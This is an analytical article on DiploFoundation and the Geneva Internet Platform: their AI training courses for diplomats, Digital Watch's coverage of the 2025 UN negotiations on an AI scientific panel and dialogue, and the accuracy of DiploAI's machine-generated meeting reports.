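# DiploFoundation and the Geneva Internet Platform on AI diplomacy

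## The two organisations and their training for diplomats

DiploFoundation (Diplo) is a small Maltese-Swiss non-profit that trains diplomats, mostly online, in diplomacy and the politics of technology. It also runs the Geneva Internet Platform (GIP), which the Swiss authorities started in 2014 as a forum for debate on digital policy. The GIP publishes Digital Watch, a website that reports on digital policy, including the United Nations' negotiations on artificial intelligence (AI). Jovan Kurbalija heads both Diplo and the GIP, which share an address in Geneva.

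The two organisations' work on AI is part of a field called AI diplomacy, which covers both negotiations between states over how to govern AI and diplomats' own use of AI, for instance to summarise documents or prepare for talks. Diplo teaches both subjects and builds a set of software tools for diplomats called DiploAI. Most of the published information about this work comes from Diplo itself, so the source of each figure matters.

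The setting is International Geneva, the usual name for the UN bodies, other international organisations, diplomatic missions and NGOs based in the city, including the World Health Organization and the Red Cross. The Swiss government counted 183 UN member states with representation in Geneva in 2025. The UN's Geneva office serviced around 6,000 meetings in 2022, according to the Geneva Internet Platform. Some small and developing countries cannot afford a mission in the city. Diplo's stated purpose, according to Digital Watch's *DiploFoundation* entry, is to give small and developing countries more influence over their own futures.

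### From a unit in Malta to a foundation

In 1990 Kurbalija was a young official at the Yugoslav foreign ministry in Belgrade. Milan Jazbec, a Slovene diplomat who is a friend of his and a Diplo fellow, recalls in *It was 20 years ago today* that Kurbalija arrived there as a new colleague and left for Malta the next year to study diplomacy. In 1992 Kurbalija set up a Unit for Information Technology and Diplomacy at the Mediterranean Academy of Diplomatic Studies (MEDAC), a school for junior diplomats at the University of Malta. The academy was founded in 1990 under an agreement between Malta and Switzerland, according to MEDAC's *About us* page. In November 2002, after the unit had spent ten years on training and research, the two governments turned it into an independent foundation, DiploFoundation.

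Kurbalija then moved into UN internet policy. He sat on the UN Working Group on Internet Governance in 2004 and 2005, according to Digital Watch's *Jovan Kurbalija* profile, and advised the chair of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) from 2006 to 2010. The IGF, first held in 2006, is the UN's annual open forum where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss internet policy without taking binding decisions. Kurbalija also wrote the textbook *Introduction to Internet Governance*, which has appeared in 11 languages.

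In 2018 and 2019 he worked for the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, a group of outside experts and public figures. The United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* page lists him as executive director of the Panel's secretariat, the small staff that supported the members' deliberations. He shared that post with Amandeep Singh Gill of India. He took leave from Diplo and the GIP while he held it, according to ITIF's *Jovan Kurbalija* page. Some biographies overstate the job, such as Modern Diplomacy's *Jovan Kurbalija* page, which has him as executive director of the Panel itself.

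### Who pays, and what "neutral" can mean

*Ministry for Foreign Affairs and Tourism* (2024), a budget document from Malta's finance ministry, lists €125,000 for Diplo in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. That is about 4% of Diplo's 2024 income, which Diplo's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives as €3,146,703, up from €2,864,734 in 2023. The foundation ended 2024 with a surplus of €96,409. It counted 51 "staff and associates", including an 11-person management team, across offices in Malta, Geneva, Belgrade and Washington. This is a head count, not the number of full-time posts.

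Diplo's accounts don't show how much of its €3.1 million income is Swiss, because they give income as a single line with no split by funder. The same report lists projects with the European Union, the Ford Foundation, the Swiss and German development agencies and the US mission in Geneva, and Diplo also earns course fees. The Geneva Internet Platform's *About GIP* page gives no figure for the Swiss contribution either. According to the page, the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA) and the Federal Office of Communications initiated the platform, and its steering committee consists of these two bodies and the Republic and State of Geneva.

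The GIP nonetheless presents itself as "a neutral and inclusive space for digital policy debates". It says most global actors recognise it as one, but it cites no survey and names none of them. Diplo's annual report acknowledges the sponsor's interest more openly, describing the GIP as "contributing directly to Switzerland's foreign policy goals in the digital sphere". The Swiss cabinet approved CHF 269 million to keep Geneva a leading centre of global governance, "giving Switzerland a stronger voice in international affairs", in the words of the FDFA's *The Federal Council is strengthening International Geneva's position*. A former Swiss ambassador chairs Diplo's board, and the head of international affairs at the communications office appears on Diplo's list of lecturers and fellows.

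None of this is evidence that Swiss officials shape what Digital Watch publishes. Swiss funding is probably not much of a problem for a delegate who wants to meet American, Chinese and African diplomats in one place, since Switzerland has less at stake in most of their disputes than they do. It is a problem on one question, where the world should hold its talks on AI, because Switzerland has a direct interest in the answer being Geneva. Diplo's arguments for Geneva therefore deserve the same caution as those of any interested party.

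### How the courses work

Training is Diplo's oldest activity, which it still calls its core mission. A typical online class has up to 30 participants and a lecturer or small teaching team. Each week, participants read a lecture text in a virtual classroom and attach comments to the sentences or passages they want to question. Lecturers and classmates reply in the same place. The week also includes quizzes, group tasks and simulated negotiations, and ends with a live session by video or text chat.

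The approach suits people with jobs in different time zones, because participants don't have to be online at the same time for most of the discussion. It depends heavily on how much the lecturers write back. Some courses carry credits from the University of Malta, and a few participants go on to a master's degree in contemporary diplomacy that Diplo runs with the university. The master's programme admitted nine people in 2024.

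Diplo's teaching has shifted with the technology. Kurbalija told the Geneva broadcaster Léman Bleu that Diplo once trained diplomats "to understand the internet" and now helps them to grasp and negotiate questions about AI, as reported in Digital Watch's *Kurbalija* interview. The change is smaller than his description suggests. Most of the 26 different courses in Diplo's 2024 catalogue were on established subjects such as diplomatic law, economic diplomacy, cybersecurity and internet governance. Four had AI in the title, and three of those were new that year, after large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) had reached the public. They included a course for diplomats on writing prompts.

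Training on other subjects also uses AI. In June 2024, for example, 22 West African diplomats and officials met in Accra to rehearse a UN negotiation on cybersecurity, using custom chatbots and translation tools.

In 2026 Diplo offered a course called AI in Diplomacy, advertised for June at €500. It lasts five weeks and has four modules: why AI matters to diplomats, where foreign ministries already use it, AI in negotiations, and AI in reporting. In the reporting module, participants use AI tools to produce first drafts and condense long documents. Diplo's €550 online course, AI Technology, Policy and Governance, covers AI governance.

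These newer courses are short. In 2025 Diplo began cutting its standard eight-week courses to four weeks of teaching to fit the schedules of working professionals. Diplo says the shorter courses lose no depth, but that is hard to accept without a comparison of what participants learn in each format, which it has not published.

### The AI Apprenticeship

Diplo's most promoted course is the AI Apprenticeship, in which people with no technical background learn about AI by building a small AI system. Forty participants took the first edition, from October to December 2024. Three more editions followed in 2025, one of them for staff of international organisations in Geneva.

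The September to November 2025 edition, described in Diplo's *AI Apprenticeship online course*, lasted eight weeks. It began with a week introducing the course and online learning, followed by three two-week modules and a final week for submitting the final project. Each module had a week of theory, ending with a live class, and a week of practical work, ending with an open session where participants could bring problems to the lecturers, Kurbalija and Katarina Bojović, Diplo's director of digital diplomacy.

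For the project, each participant builds a chatbot on a subject of their choice within diplomacy, international relations or digital governance. Participants first collect documents on the subject and write instructions for how the chatbot should answer. In the second module, they learn about a model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine its output) and practise fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. They also check the chatbot's answers and adjust the chatbot. The third module covers AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and hallucinations (confident-sounding false statements in a model's output). By then, participants are revising their chatbots in response to users' comments.

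Diplo aims the course at diplomats and other officials, staff of international organisations, researchers and people in companies who work on AI policy. Applicants need good English and four to six hours a week. The fee was €990, with 15% off for former Diplo students and partial scholarships for applicants from developing countries. Competing courses had similar fees. UNITAR, the UN's training institute, charged $800 in June 2026 for its three-month online course *AI Essentials for Decision Makers*, while the Geneva Graduate Institute charged CHF 880 for two days of classroom teaching on practical AI for diplomats in its *AI Essentials* programme.

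Diplo is lengthening its *AI Apprenticeship online course* while shortening its others. The version announced for September 2027 has four modules over nine weeks, costs the same as before, and will run only if at least 15 people apply. It gives more room to retrieval, a method in which software splits documents into short passages ("chunks") and gives the model the ones that best match a question. Retrieval is a sensible thing to teach diplomats, who will often want answers from their own ministry's files. But the outline no longer mentions agents, which would be an odd omission in 2027 if the lessons also leave them out.

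### The case for learning by building

Kurbalija's *How to train diplomats for the AI era?* sets out the argument about teaching behind the course. In countries with a long diplomatic tradition, candidates study, sit an exam, and then learn practical skills such as negotiation and languages. Kurbalija would keep all of that, but he thinks diplomats' and policymakers' understanding of AI lags well behind its political importance. Since the technology changes fast and younger diplomats learn differently, he concludes that teaching methods have to change along with the syllabus.

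He then adapts the method to the audience. Senior people get a "master briefing" of 60 to 90 minutes that starts with patterns and probability, moves on to neural networks, and ends with security, ethics and data governance. Those with more time build an AI application. Others represent states in a mock negotiation on an AI agreement, or take a short course just before a real negotiation for which they need it. Another course is a walk through Geneva's botanical garden that uses nature as a source of metaphors for AI.

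People who build their own chatbot and see it give a wrong answer because a document is missing, or a different answer after a small change to the prompt, learn something about AI that a lecture might not teach. That should make them harder to fool, whether by salespeople or by other delegations. Michal Natorski, a Maastricht academic whose testimonial Diplo printed, described the benefit as being able to "ask the right questions to the right people about AI".

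It is less clear whether this training makes diplomats better negotiators. Much of what states argue about is a matter of law and interests, such as who decides, who pays and which uses of AI an agreement should cover. Fine-tuning a model won't clarify these questions. A diplomat with 40 free hours might be better off studying the negotiating texts. Kurbalija doesn't compare the options. His examples show that Diplo has held each kind of training, but he cites no test to support his claim that the walking courses have "proven effective in enhancing understanding".

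### Numbers trained, and results

According to Diplo's *From classrooms to workflows*, 640 people took 26 online courses in 2025, the latest year with annual figures. That was about 25 people per course, and 92% of participants completed their courses. Another 225 people attended eight custom training events for institutions, including ones for EU staff in Geneva and the Polish Diplomatic Academy. Diplo counted more than 8,200 alumni by the end of the year.

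The share of online learners from developing and least developed countries was 64%, down from the 75% given the year before in Digital Watch's *Diplo Academy redefines diplomatic training with AI*. Diplo presents the 64% as a sign of its "continued emphasis on inclusive access". It hasn't explained the 11-point fall, though it should, given its mission to strengthen small and developing states. The cause may simply be a different mix of courses.

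Some of the other figures are inconsistent or hard to date. Digital Watch lists 31 online courses for 2024, while the annual report lists 30. The report also states that Maltese money paid for places for 62 participants from 16 small states and 112 from 43 developing countries, but within half a page it links the scheme to 2022, 2023 and 2024, so it is unclear which year the totals cover.

The 92% completion rate is high and shows that the courses hold people's attention, or at least that people who have applied, and in many cases paid, tend to finish. It doesn't measure what they learnt. Diplo has not published any tests of participants before and after a course, or any follow-up of what they did differently at work, and there seems to be no outside evaluation of the training. The University of Malta's accreditation provides an independent check on academic standards, but only for some courses.

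Repeat clients are the best indirect evidence that the courses are useful. Mexico's foreign ministry has sent more than 800 diplomats through Diplo's online courses since 2004, including 72 in 2024, and it renewed the arrangement that December. A ministry might do that out of habit or because the price is acceptable, but it probably wouldn't keep sending staff for twenty years to courses they found useless.

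## How Digital Watch follows UN negotiations on AI

Diplo's courses can prepare a diplomat for a negotiation, but a small mission will still find it hard to follow the talks from week to week. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page lists 12 meetings for member states on a single AI resolution between January and June 2025. The talks took place in New York, where a country with only a few diplomats would have struggled to send someone every time. Officials in Geneva or at home had to rely on other people's accounts.

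Digital Watch publishes short news updates, each on one development, such as a new draft or a call for candidates. Each of its process pages collects material on one negotiation. The *Global Digital Compact* page, for example, has updates, meeting reports, background on the topics, countries' positions and Sorina Teleanu's detailed analysis of the first draft. Event pages give the programme and registration rules for a meeting. Readers can also subscribe to a weekly or monthly newsletter. Digital Watch describes its curators as "a dedicated team of experts from around the world", and it invites organisations to send in updates about themselves.

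An official with an hour a week could use Digital Watch to learn which text is current and roughly what has changed. The 2025 negotiation over two new UN bodies is a good test of how reliable its summaries are, because the UN published the drafts and anyone can compare the two.

### Two new bodies

In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy. Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel* reported that they committed in it to create an expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and a discussion forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They left the details to later talks. The president of the General Assembly asked the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, to lead these talks as co-facilitators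 and draft the text.

The Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, A/RES/79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write a yearly report that synthesises existing research and is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel presents the report at the Dialogue, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Neither body deals with military AI.

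The final text followed an elements paper (an outline of ideas from the first consultations), a zero draft and at least four revisions (Rev1 to Rev4). Two clauses changed repeatedly during the drafting.

| Text (2025) | Who picks the Panel | Where the Dialogue meets |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Open nominations, with a selection committee overseeing them | Alongside existing UN meetings, including in New York and Geneva |
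| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; Assembly elects 40 advisers | New York in 2025, Geneva in 2026; states may offer to host later meetings |
| Rev1, 15 May | A 20-member committee appoints all 40 members | Geneva in 2026; a new UN plenary on AI decides the next place |
| Rev2, 4 June | Secretary-General recommends a "closed list" of 40; Assembly appoints them | Geneva in 2026, New York in 2027; no rule for later years |
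| Rev3, 24 June | As Rev2, without the word "closed"; at most two members per nationality | As Rev2, plus alternation between the two cities |
| Rev4, 17 July | As Rev3, but the limit is two per affiliation, and the line on states' nominations is gone | As Rev3 |
| Resolution, 26 August | As Rev4, but with both limits, and states' nominations are back | As Rev3 |

The selection clause was a dispute about control. The ICC (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce, reproduced the zero draft with its comments. In that version, the Secretary-General's 20 experts would have overseen everything the Panel published, with the Assembly's 40 advisers contributing. In Rev1 the co-facilitators put a committee in charge of appointments instead. States would have nominated half of its members and the Secretary-General would have appointed the rest, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution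 for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). (CADE is a civil society project on digital policy in which Diplo takes part.)

Three weeks later, Rev2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* dropped the committee. The Secretary-General would instead hold an open call and recommend a closed list, which the Assembly would presumably have had to accept or reject as a whole. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the rights organisation Global Partners Digital, called Rev2 "a clear regression" with a "more state-centric" appointment process. Global Partners Digital is right that an independent committee would have given some protection from political bargaining. "State-centric" is more doubtful, since the Secretary-General gained most from the change. States kept the final approval and a promise that their nominations would get "due consideration".

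In Rev2 and Rev3, the promise of "due consideration" also covered "other nominations". The United Nations text of Rev4 replaces the promise with a phrase about candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. The resolution kept that phrase and restored the promise, but only for member states. This may not matter much in practice, because individuals could still apply through the open call and "due consideration" requires very little of the Secretary-General.

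Rev2 had no rule on alternating between Geneva and New York, but it still placed the 2026 Dialogue in Geneva, alongside the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit, and the 2027 Dialogue in New York, alongside a UN technology forum. Geneva lost only its claim to host later Dialogues, and only for 20 days. Even the restored rule guarantees little, because the Assembly may reconsider both bodies' terms when it reviews the Compact in its 82nd session, which starts in September 2027.

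### How accurate the summaries were

Digital Watch covered the drafts mostly by listing what had changed from one to the next. CADE's site carries many of the same texts. For example, its *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* page matches Digital Watch's. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) credits Digital Watch with the "regular updates" on the drafts.

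The summaries cover large changes well. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reported that the draft no longer included the appointment committee or the rotation. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) noted the return of the alternation, the nationality limit and a ban on UN employees.

Digital Watch's coverage is also useful on paragraph 8, which deals with what governments should eventually agree on AI. Its Rev2 summary missed the paragraph, although the co-facilitators had proposed a "substantive chapter on AI governance" in the review of the Compact. Digital Watch followed the paragraph closely from Rev3 on. Rev3 itself called for a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance. Rev4 changed this to a declaration that states would negotiate and others could endorse.

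The adopted resolution no longer requires governments to produce a declaration. Under paragraph 8, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will instead hold consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into the review. Governments have therefore agreed to consult rather than negotiate. In its account of the resolution, CADE called this the most significant change since Rev4, which seems right, and added that the Rev3 version had been contentious. The co-chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, the Assembly's president appointed them in October 2026 to chair the meeting in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

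The coverage is weaker on how Panel members are chosen. CADE's *Elements Paper for Scientific Panel on AI* left out the selection committee, so readers couldn't tell that the committee in Rev1 revived an earlier idea. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) omitted who could nominate experts, the equal division of the 40 advisers' seats among regions, and the invitation to states to host later Dialogues. No summary from Rev2 onwards mentioned nominations by member states, either when the line on them was removed or when it was restored. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) presented the new phrase about developing countries as a gain for inclusivity but didn't mention the line it replaced, which a small state with a candidate in mind would have wanted to know about.

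The summaries also contain two plain mistakes. The Rev2 summary gives 2025 as Rev1's target for the first Dialogue, but the Rev1 summary gives 2026. The writer probably confused Rev1 with the zero draft. The Rev4 summary also describes a change from "shall contribute" to "will contribute", in a paragraph on training and other support for developing countries, as stronger language, when it is if anything weaker. In Rev3 the Assembly "decides" that the two bodies' work shall contribute, while in Rev4 it only "stresses" that their work will.

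For a working diplomat, the worst omission from the Rev4 summary was the deadline for objecting to the draft. The summary begins by reporting that states "continue negotiations". But Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), in their letter of 17 July circulating the draft, put it under a silence procedure until 1 p.m. the next day, which meant it would count as agreed unless a state objected by then. Missions in New York received the letter directly, but an official elsewhere who relied on the summary would not have known there was a day left to object.

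Digital Watch's list of drafts ends with Rev4, but the text changed again before adoption. *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025), a blog post that copies the UN's list of documents, includes a Rev5 dated 1 August.

### Finding out who wanted a change

Even a perfect comparison of drafts would seldom show who had pressed for a change, which a diplomat looking for allies needs to know. In a typical letter, dated 4 June, the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, said they had based Rev2 on member states' edits and their own "bridging proposals", but did not name any state. Outsiders saw little of the talks. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*, complained that civil society, academia and industry had been invited only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time.

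Public statements offer some evidence of who sought the changes. Global Partners Digital reported in mid-June that the G77 (a bloc of developing countries) and China were not ready to support Rev2 and wanted more help for developing countries. A week later, Rev3 expanded "capacity gaps" into a long clause on skills, access to AI applications and high-performance computing. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) listed "meaningful participation in nomination processes" among its demands. Rahimi-Midani reported that Iran had gone further, insisting that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States". These states are therefore the most likely source of the restored line on nominations, though the timing is only circumstantial evidence.

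A resolution can match a stakeholder's request without having been influenced by it. For example, the ICC asked the co-facilitators to replace the zero draft's "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform" with the Compact's wording, "governments and all relevant stakeholders", and the resolution uses the Compact's phrase. Business lobbying may have led to the change, but the co-facilitators could easily have returned to agreed language without prompting.

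It is even harder to tell who restored the alternation between Geneva and New York, which the G77's statement doesn't mention. Switzerland, which helps fund Digital Watch, had an obvious interest in it, but the coverage of the clause shows no sign of favouring Geneva. Digital Watch reported the clause's removal and return in the same flat tone as everything else. The coverage would be more useful if it linked each contested clause to the public statements about it, much as the Compact page collects countries' positions.

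### The first Dialogue, July 2026

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Before the meeting, Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* page listed the four themes (AI's opportunities and implications, gaps between countries, safety, and human rights) and the registration deadline, warned that nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity, and pointed to the UN's live stream.

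At the opening, the Panel presented a preliminary report warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The meeting itself produced a summary by the co-chairs. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists the summary's four areas of "emerging convergence", which few delegations would object to: AI holds promise if countries build capacity as well as gain access; deep divides in computing power and skills persist; human rights, and especially children, need protection; and no government or company can govern AI alone.

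The resolution provides for the Dialogue's co-chairs to write a summary, not for states to adopt a text. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) therefore goes too far in reporting the outcome as if the Dialogue had issued a collective call. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) more carefully describes the summary as a record of discussions and areas of convergence.

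Sources disagree about attendance. CADE's report on the co-chairs' summary gives more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the German foundation FES, gives around 4,000 people from more than 170 countries. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the UN as convening "all 193 member states", but if the other two figures are roughly right, that must be the number invited. The figure of 163 delegations is the safest to quote, with the co-chairs' summary as the source.

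The absence of the United States mattered more than the total number of missing countries. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, pointed to this absence and noted that US policies shape both the AI industry and other governments' positions. They also found that the discussions seldom identified who was responsible for the harms they covered, and largely left out domestic surveillance and AI in war. AI in war was missing partly because the Dialogue excludes military AI. CADE's short item on the co-chairs' summary includes none of this criticism.

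CADE covered critics elsewhere, in its *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, which described campaigners' request that the co-chairs include "red lines", such as bans on biometric mass surveillance and social scoring. The four areas of convergence include no such ban. Readers would have to compare the two items themselves to see that the campaigners' request had not been met.

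Diplo now uses AI to help produce reports on individual sessions, which readers need for detail on who spoke and what they proposed. The *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page on eTrade for all, which has the same text as Digital Watch's, lists 11 sessions under "Session reports". The UN has put transcripts of the plenaries online, including the opening in *Setting the Scene*, so readers can check the reports on those sessions against what speakers said.

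## The humAInism project and AI-written conference reports

On 27 November 2019, before Diplo used AI to write up meetings, Kurbalija presented humAInism at the IGF in Berlin. The project aimed to use AI to help people work out how to govern AI. DiploFoundation's *HumAInism project* (2019) describes two pillars. In the first, AI would help policymakers manage the complexity of AI regulation, while humans would make the final decisions. In the second, the project would feed neural networks as much human knowledge as possible and see what they generated as "a new social contract", a basic agreement on how people should live together in the digital age.

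The project was due to launch in early 2020. For about six months, technology companies would feed material into the networks, and social scientists would then discuss the output. The hardest part was choosing the material. Many cultures pass on their knowledge orally, and a network that learns only from writing would miss that knowledge. Diplo planned to find partners who would write it down. This remedy looks weak because someone still has to decide whose version of a tradition to record, and a few new transcripts will have little influence compared with whole libraries in English unless the builders deliberately give them more weight.

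Audience members asked how the project would select texts objectively. Kurbalija replied that universal objectivity is impossible and that the project would rely on transparency and explainability. A public list of texts would let critics object to the selection, but it wouldn't explain why a network had drafted one clause rather than another. Others asked what would happen if the result was undesirable. Kurbalija accepted that it might be, but said the attempt would still clarify what AI could do. He ended by asking everyone to suggest three books for the networks. If only people at a UN internet forum were asked, their suggestions would be a poor sample of human knowledge.

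In *Artificial intelligence (AI) and the human condition*, Petru Dumitriu, a Romanian diplomat and Diplo fellow, called the initiative wise but doubted that a social contract was the right place to start. He wanted to redefine the human condition first, because people were already handing memory, languages and navigation over to algorithms. He feared a split between a minority of coders and a majority of users, and a new totalitarianism if those who controlled the technology abused it. The point about coders is the most damaging to the plan, because whoever picks the data and sets up the network has great influence over the draft contract, and most of the people it is meant to bind couldn't inspect that work.

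Diplo doesn't appear to have published a social contract drafted by AI. Its slides in UNCTAD's *Biases about biases* are undated but list later tools, and they still present the new social contract as a question and recommend "better codifying oral cultures".

### From a speech generator to DiploAI

The project produced the Speech Generator, a program that Katharina Höne, then Diplo's director of research, described in 2020 in *GPT-3 for diplomacy?*. Users chose an opinion on each of several topics in digital policy and cybersecurity, and the program assembled a speech. It used a chain of small algorithms, each of which found key phrases, recommended paragraphs on a topic, or summarised them. Users who disliked the result could go back and adjust a step. Höne called it an illustration, not a full application for diplomats.

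She contrasted this design with GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model of that year. She suspected that diplomacy needed more specialised systems, but admitted she hadn't been able to test this. Diplo later moved partly towards the general-purpose approach, though it kept the idea of splitting a job into steps. Its next system, DiploGPT, combines speech recognition, information retrieval and text generation, using both proprietary and open-source components, according to Switzerland, which sponsored some of the work.

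Switzerland called the project DiploGPT in 2024, but Diplo's own account calls it DiploAI. Diplo now uses that name for its whole set of tools.

The earliest clear case of machine reporting from the UN General Assembly is from September 2023, when Diplo's "experts and AI system" covered the leaders' speeches together. DiploFoundation's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023) counted 39 speeches that mentioned AI. A year later, DiploFoundation's *UNGA79* (2024) announced the organisation's eighth consecutive year of reporting from the Assembly, which puts the first in 2017. DiploFoundation's *Just-in-time reporting from the UN Security Council* credits all eight years to DiploAI, although Diplo's human reporters produced most of that record.

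### From recording to chatbot

In October 2023 Kurbalija and Sorina Teleanu, Diplo's director of knowledge, held a session at the IGF in Kyoto on AI that communities build from their own knowledge. Kurbalija explained that a team in Belgrade ran the reporting system, which transcribed each session, summarised the transcript and turned the summary into a report. He expected the report on their session within about half an hour, according to the captions in the IGF's *Bottom-up AI and the right to be humanly imperfect* (2023).

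DiploFoundation's *Bottom-up AI and the right to be humanly imperfect* (2023) contains the result. It has a summary for each speaker and one for the audience. Below these, the software lists each speaker's arguments, with "supporting facts" and topic labels, and gives the speed, length and duration of their speech. The statistics show that Kurbalija spoke for 80% of the recorded time, although he had opened by promising a dialogue.

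The page also has a knowledge graph, a network diagram in which points stand for things such as speakers or topics and lines show how they are related. Kurbalija said it shows "proximity of thinking" and gave the example of Bangladesh and Slovakia, whose statements turned out to be close on climate change and digital issues. The graph could help a delegate find possible partners. It can also mislead, since two states may discuss the same topic at length precisely because they disagree about it.

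Later reports include a chatbot as the last stage. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the retrieval method taught in the AI Apprenticeship, to base its answers on passages from the transcripts. Kurbalija insisted in Kyoto that such answers should show their sources, since nobody can fully explain how the neural network arrived at them.

Training changes a model's weights, whereas retrieval leaves the model unchanged and supplies it with text to draw on. Diplo tends to blur the two. Its account of the Security Council project mentions RAG, but also describes a system "trained on a vast corpus of diplomatic knowledge". Switzerland lists about 20 official meeting transcripts as "training material", which is far too little to train a language model from scratch but might be enough for some fine-tuning. Diplo also writes of building a "knowledge base" from documents that experts supplied,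 which sounds more like retrieval. The difference matters to users because, with retrieval, staff can fill a gap by adding a document, and readers can check the passage behind an answer. Both are much harder when the model learned the material in training.

The Kyoto report carries a disclaimer that "the accuracy of these resources cannot be guaranteed". Checked against the IGF's captions, it covers most of the main arguments, including those on open-source models, data quality and the dignity of work, but its attributions are less reliable. Under "Audience", it lists Kurbalija's claim that small civil society groups can have a large impact with AI, and it attributes his remarks on unexplainable neural networks to Teleanu. It also links her contribution to five of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which nobody mentions in the captions.

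The report's biggest omission is annotation, which Kurbalija called the "key concept". He demonstrated how Diplo's staff attach comments to passages of text, and argued that these comments create high-quality data for AI.

The captions have errors too, including many garbled names and technical terms, and the IGF warns against treating them as authoritative. But they leave little doubt about who was speaking in these passages.

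### Ten meetings of the Security Council

The Security Council was harder to cover. DiploGPT had already reported on several hundred multilateral meetings, but most were about cybersecurity and technology. Switzerland, then an elected member of the Council, wanted to make the Council's debates easier to use. The Council had met for about 600 hours in 2023, and its official records are long PDF files that can take weeks to appear.

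The pilot covered ten meetings between January 2023 and October 2024. All were showcase events of the Council's rotating presidencies that touched on the New Agenda for Peace, the Secretary-General's policy paper on peace and security. Experts on the Council helped Diplo identify more than 400 topics in the paper. These topics became the basis of a taxonomy for sorting what speakers said. The experts also gave about ten rounds of feedback on the question-answering module. Diplo doesn't report an error rate before or after those rounds, so it is hard to know how much the feedback helped.

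DiploFoundation's *Unlocking UN Security Council meetings with AI* counts 583 speeches by 185 speakers, with 396,172 words in total. It gives the speaking time as 201,221.25 "min", and then as 2 days, 7 hours, 53 minutes and 41 seconds. These can't both be right. That many minutes would be almost 140 days, and the speakers would have averaged two words a minute. The conversion works if the unit is seconds:

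172,800 (2 days) + 25,200 (7 hours) + 3,180 (53 minutes) + 41 = 201,221 seconds

The true total is therefore about 56 hours, which gives a plausible rate of 118 words a minute. Diplo repeated the wrong unit when it announced the project. DiploFoundation's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) also repeats it, listing a Council meeting that December at 7,913.9 "min", a figure that is actually in seconds and equals 2 hours, 11 minutes and 54 seconds. The mistake is harmless in itself, but it suggests that nobody was checking the tables.

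### Errors in the Council reports

One of the ten meetings, on 21 October 2024, dealt with science and security. Readers can check DiploFoundation's AI-written report, *UNSC meeting* (2024), and the answers on the overview page against the official record, the UN Security Council's *9753rd meeting* (2024).

| Diplo's version | UN record | Probable source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| "Compounding ethics" of different scientific fields | "Compounding effects" | Speech recognition |
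| Scientific tools "into ALIA" | "Inter alia" | Speech recognition, then copied into an answer |
| Broken encryption "leading to cases in the International Criminal Court" | A cyberattack on the court | Live interpretation from Spanish, or speech recognition |
| "President of Switzerland" | The Swiss foreign minister, who was presiding over the Council | Summary |
| Malta proposes advanced technology for peacekeeping | Ecuador proposes it | Answer to a question |

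Readers can usually guess what a garbled word should be, but nothing about the Malta answer looks wrong, and it comes with a real quotation. The transcript and the meeting report both credit Ecuador, so the mistake arose later, in the module that the experts had spent ten rounds refining.

A subtler fault is that the summary of the meeting makes the speakers sound more united than they were. It reports that Malta wanted humans to keep control of autonomous weapons and that the United States "supported this view". In the UN record, the American delegate only backed "advancing discussion" of such weapons, while Malta wanted binding restrictions. A diplomat who trusted the summary would think the United States had taken a position it hadn't. The summary also describes China as echoing Russia and Ecuador, although China spoke before both.

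The thematic summary leaves out the real disputes. The United States criticised Russia for voting against a draft resolution on nuclear weapons in orbit, Russia accused the Americans of planning to put other weapons in space, and China attacked restrictions on technology exports. The summary also omits Japan, Slovenia and Guyana altogether, including Guyana's warning that developing countries must not become a testing ground for lethal technology. This gap is unfortunate because small developing states are the ones Diplo most wants to help. Readers would have to turn to the transcript or the separate reports on each speaker.

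Diplo and Switzerland were open about the risk. A notice on the pages states that all the content is machine-generated, that the work is experimental, and that readers should check it against the UN's record or video. That is good advice, though checking limits the time saved. The reports work best as an index. A delegate can use them to find which of ten long meetings discussed peacekeeping technology, and roughly where to look.

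### Changes since the pilot

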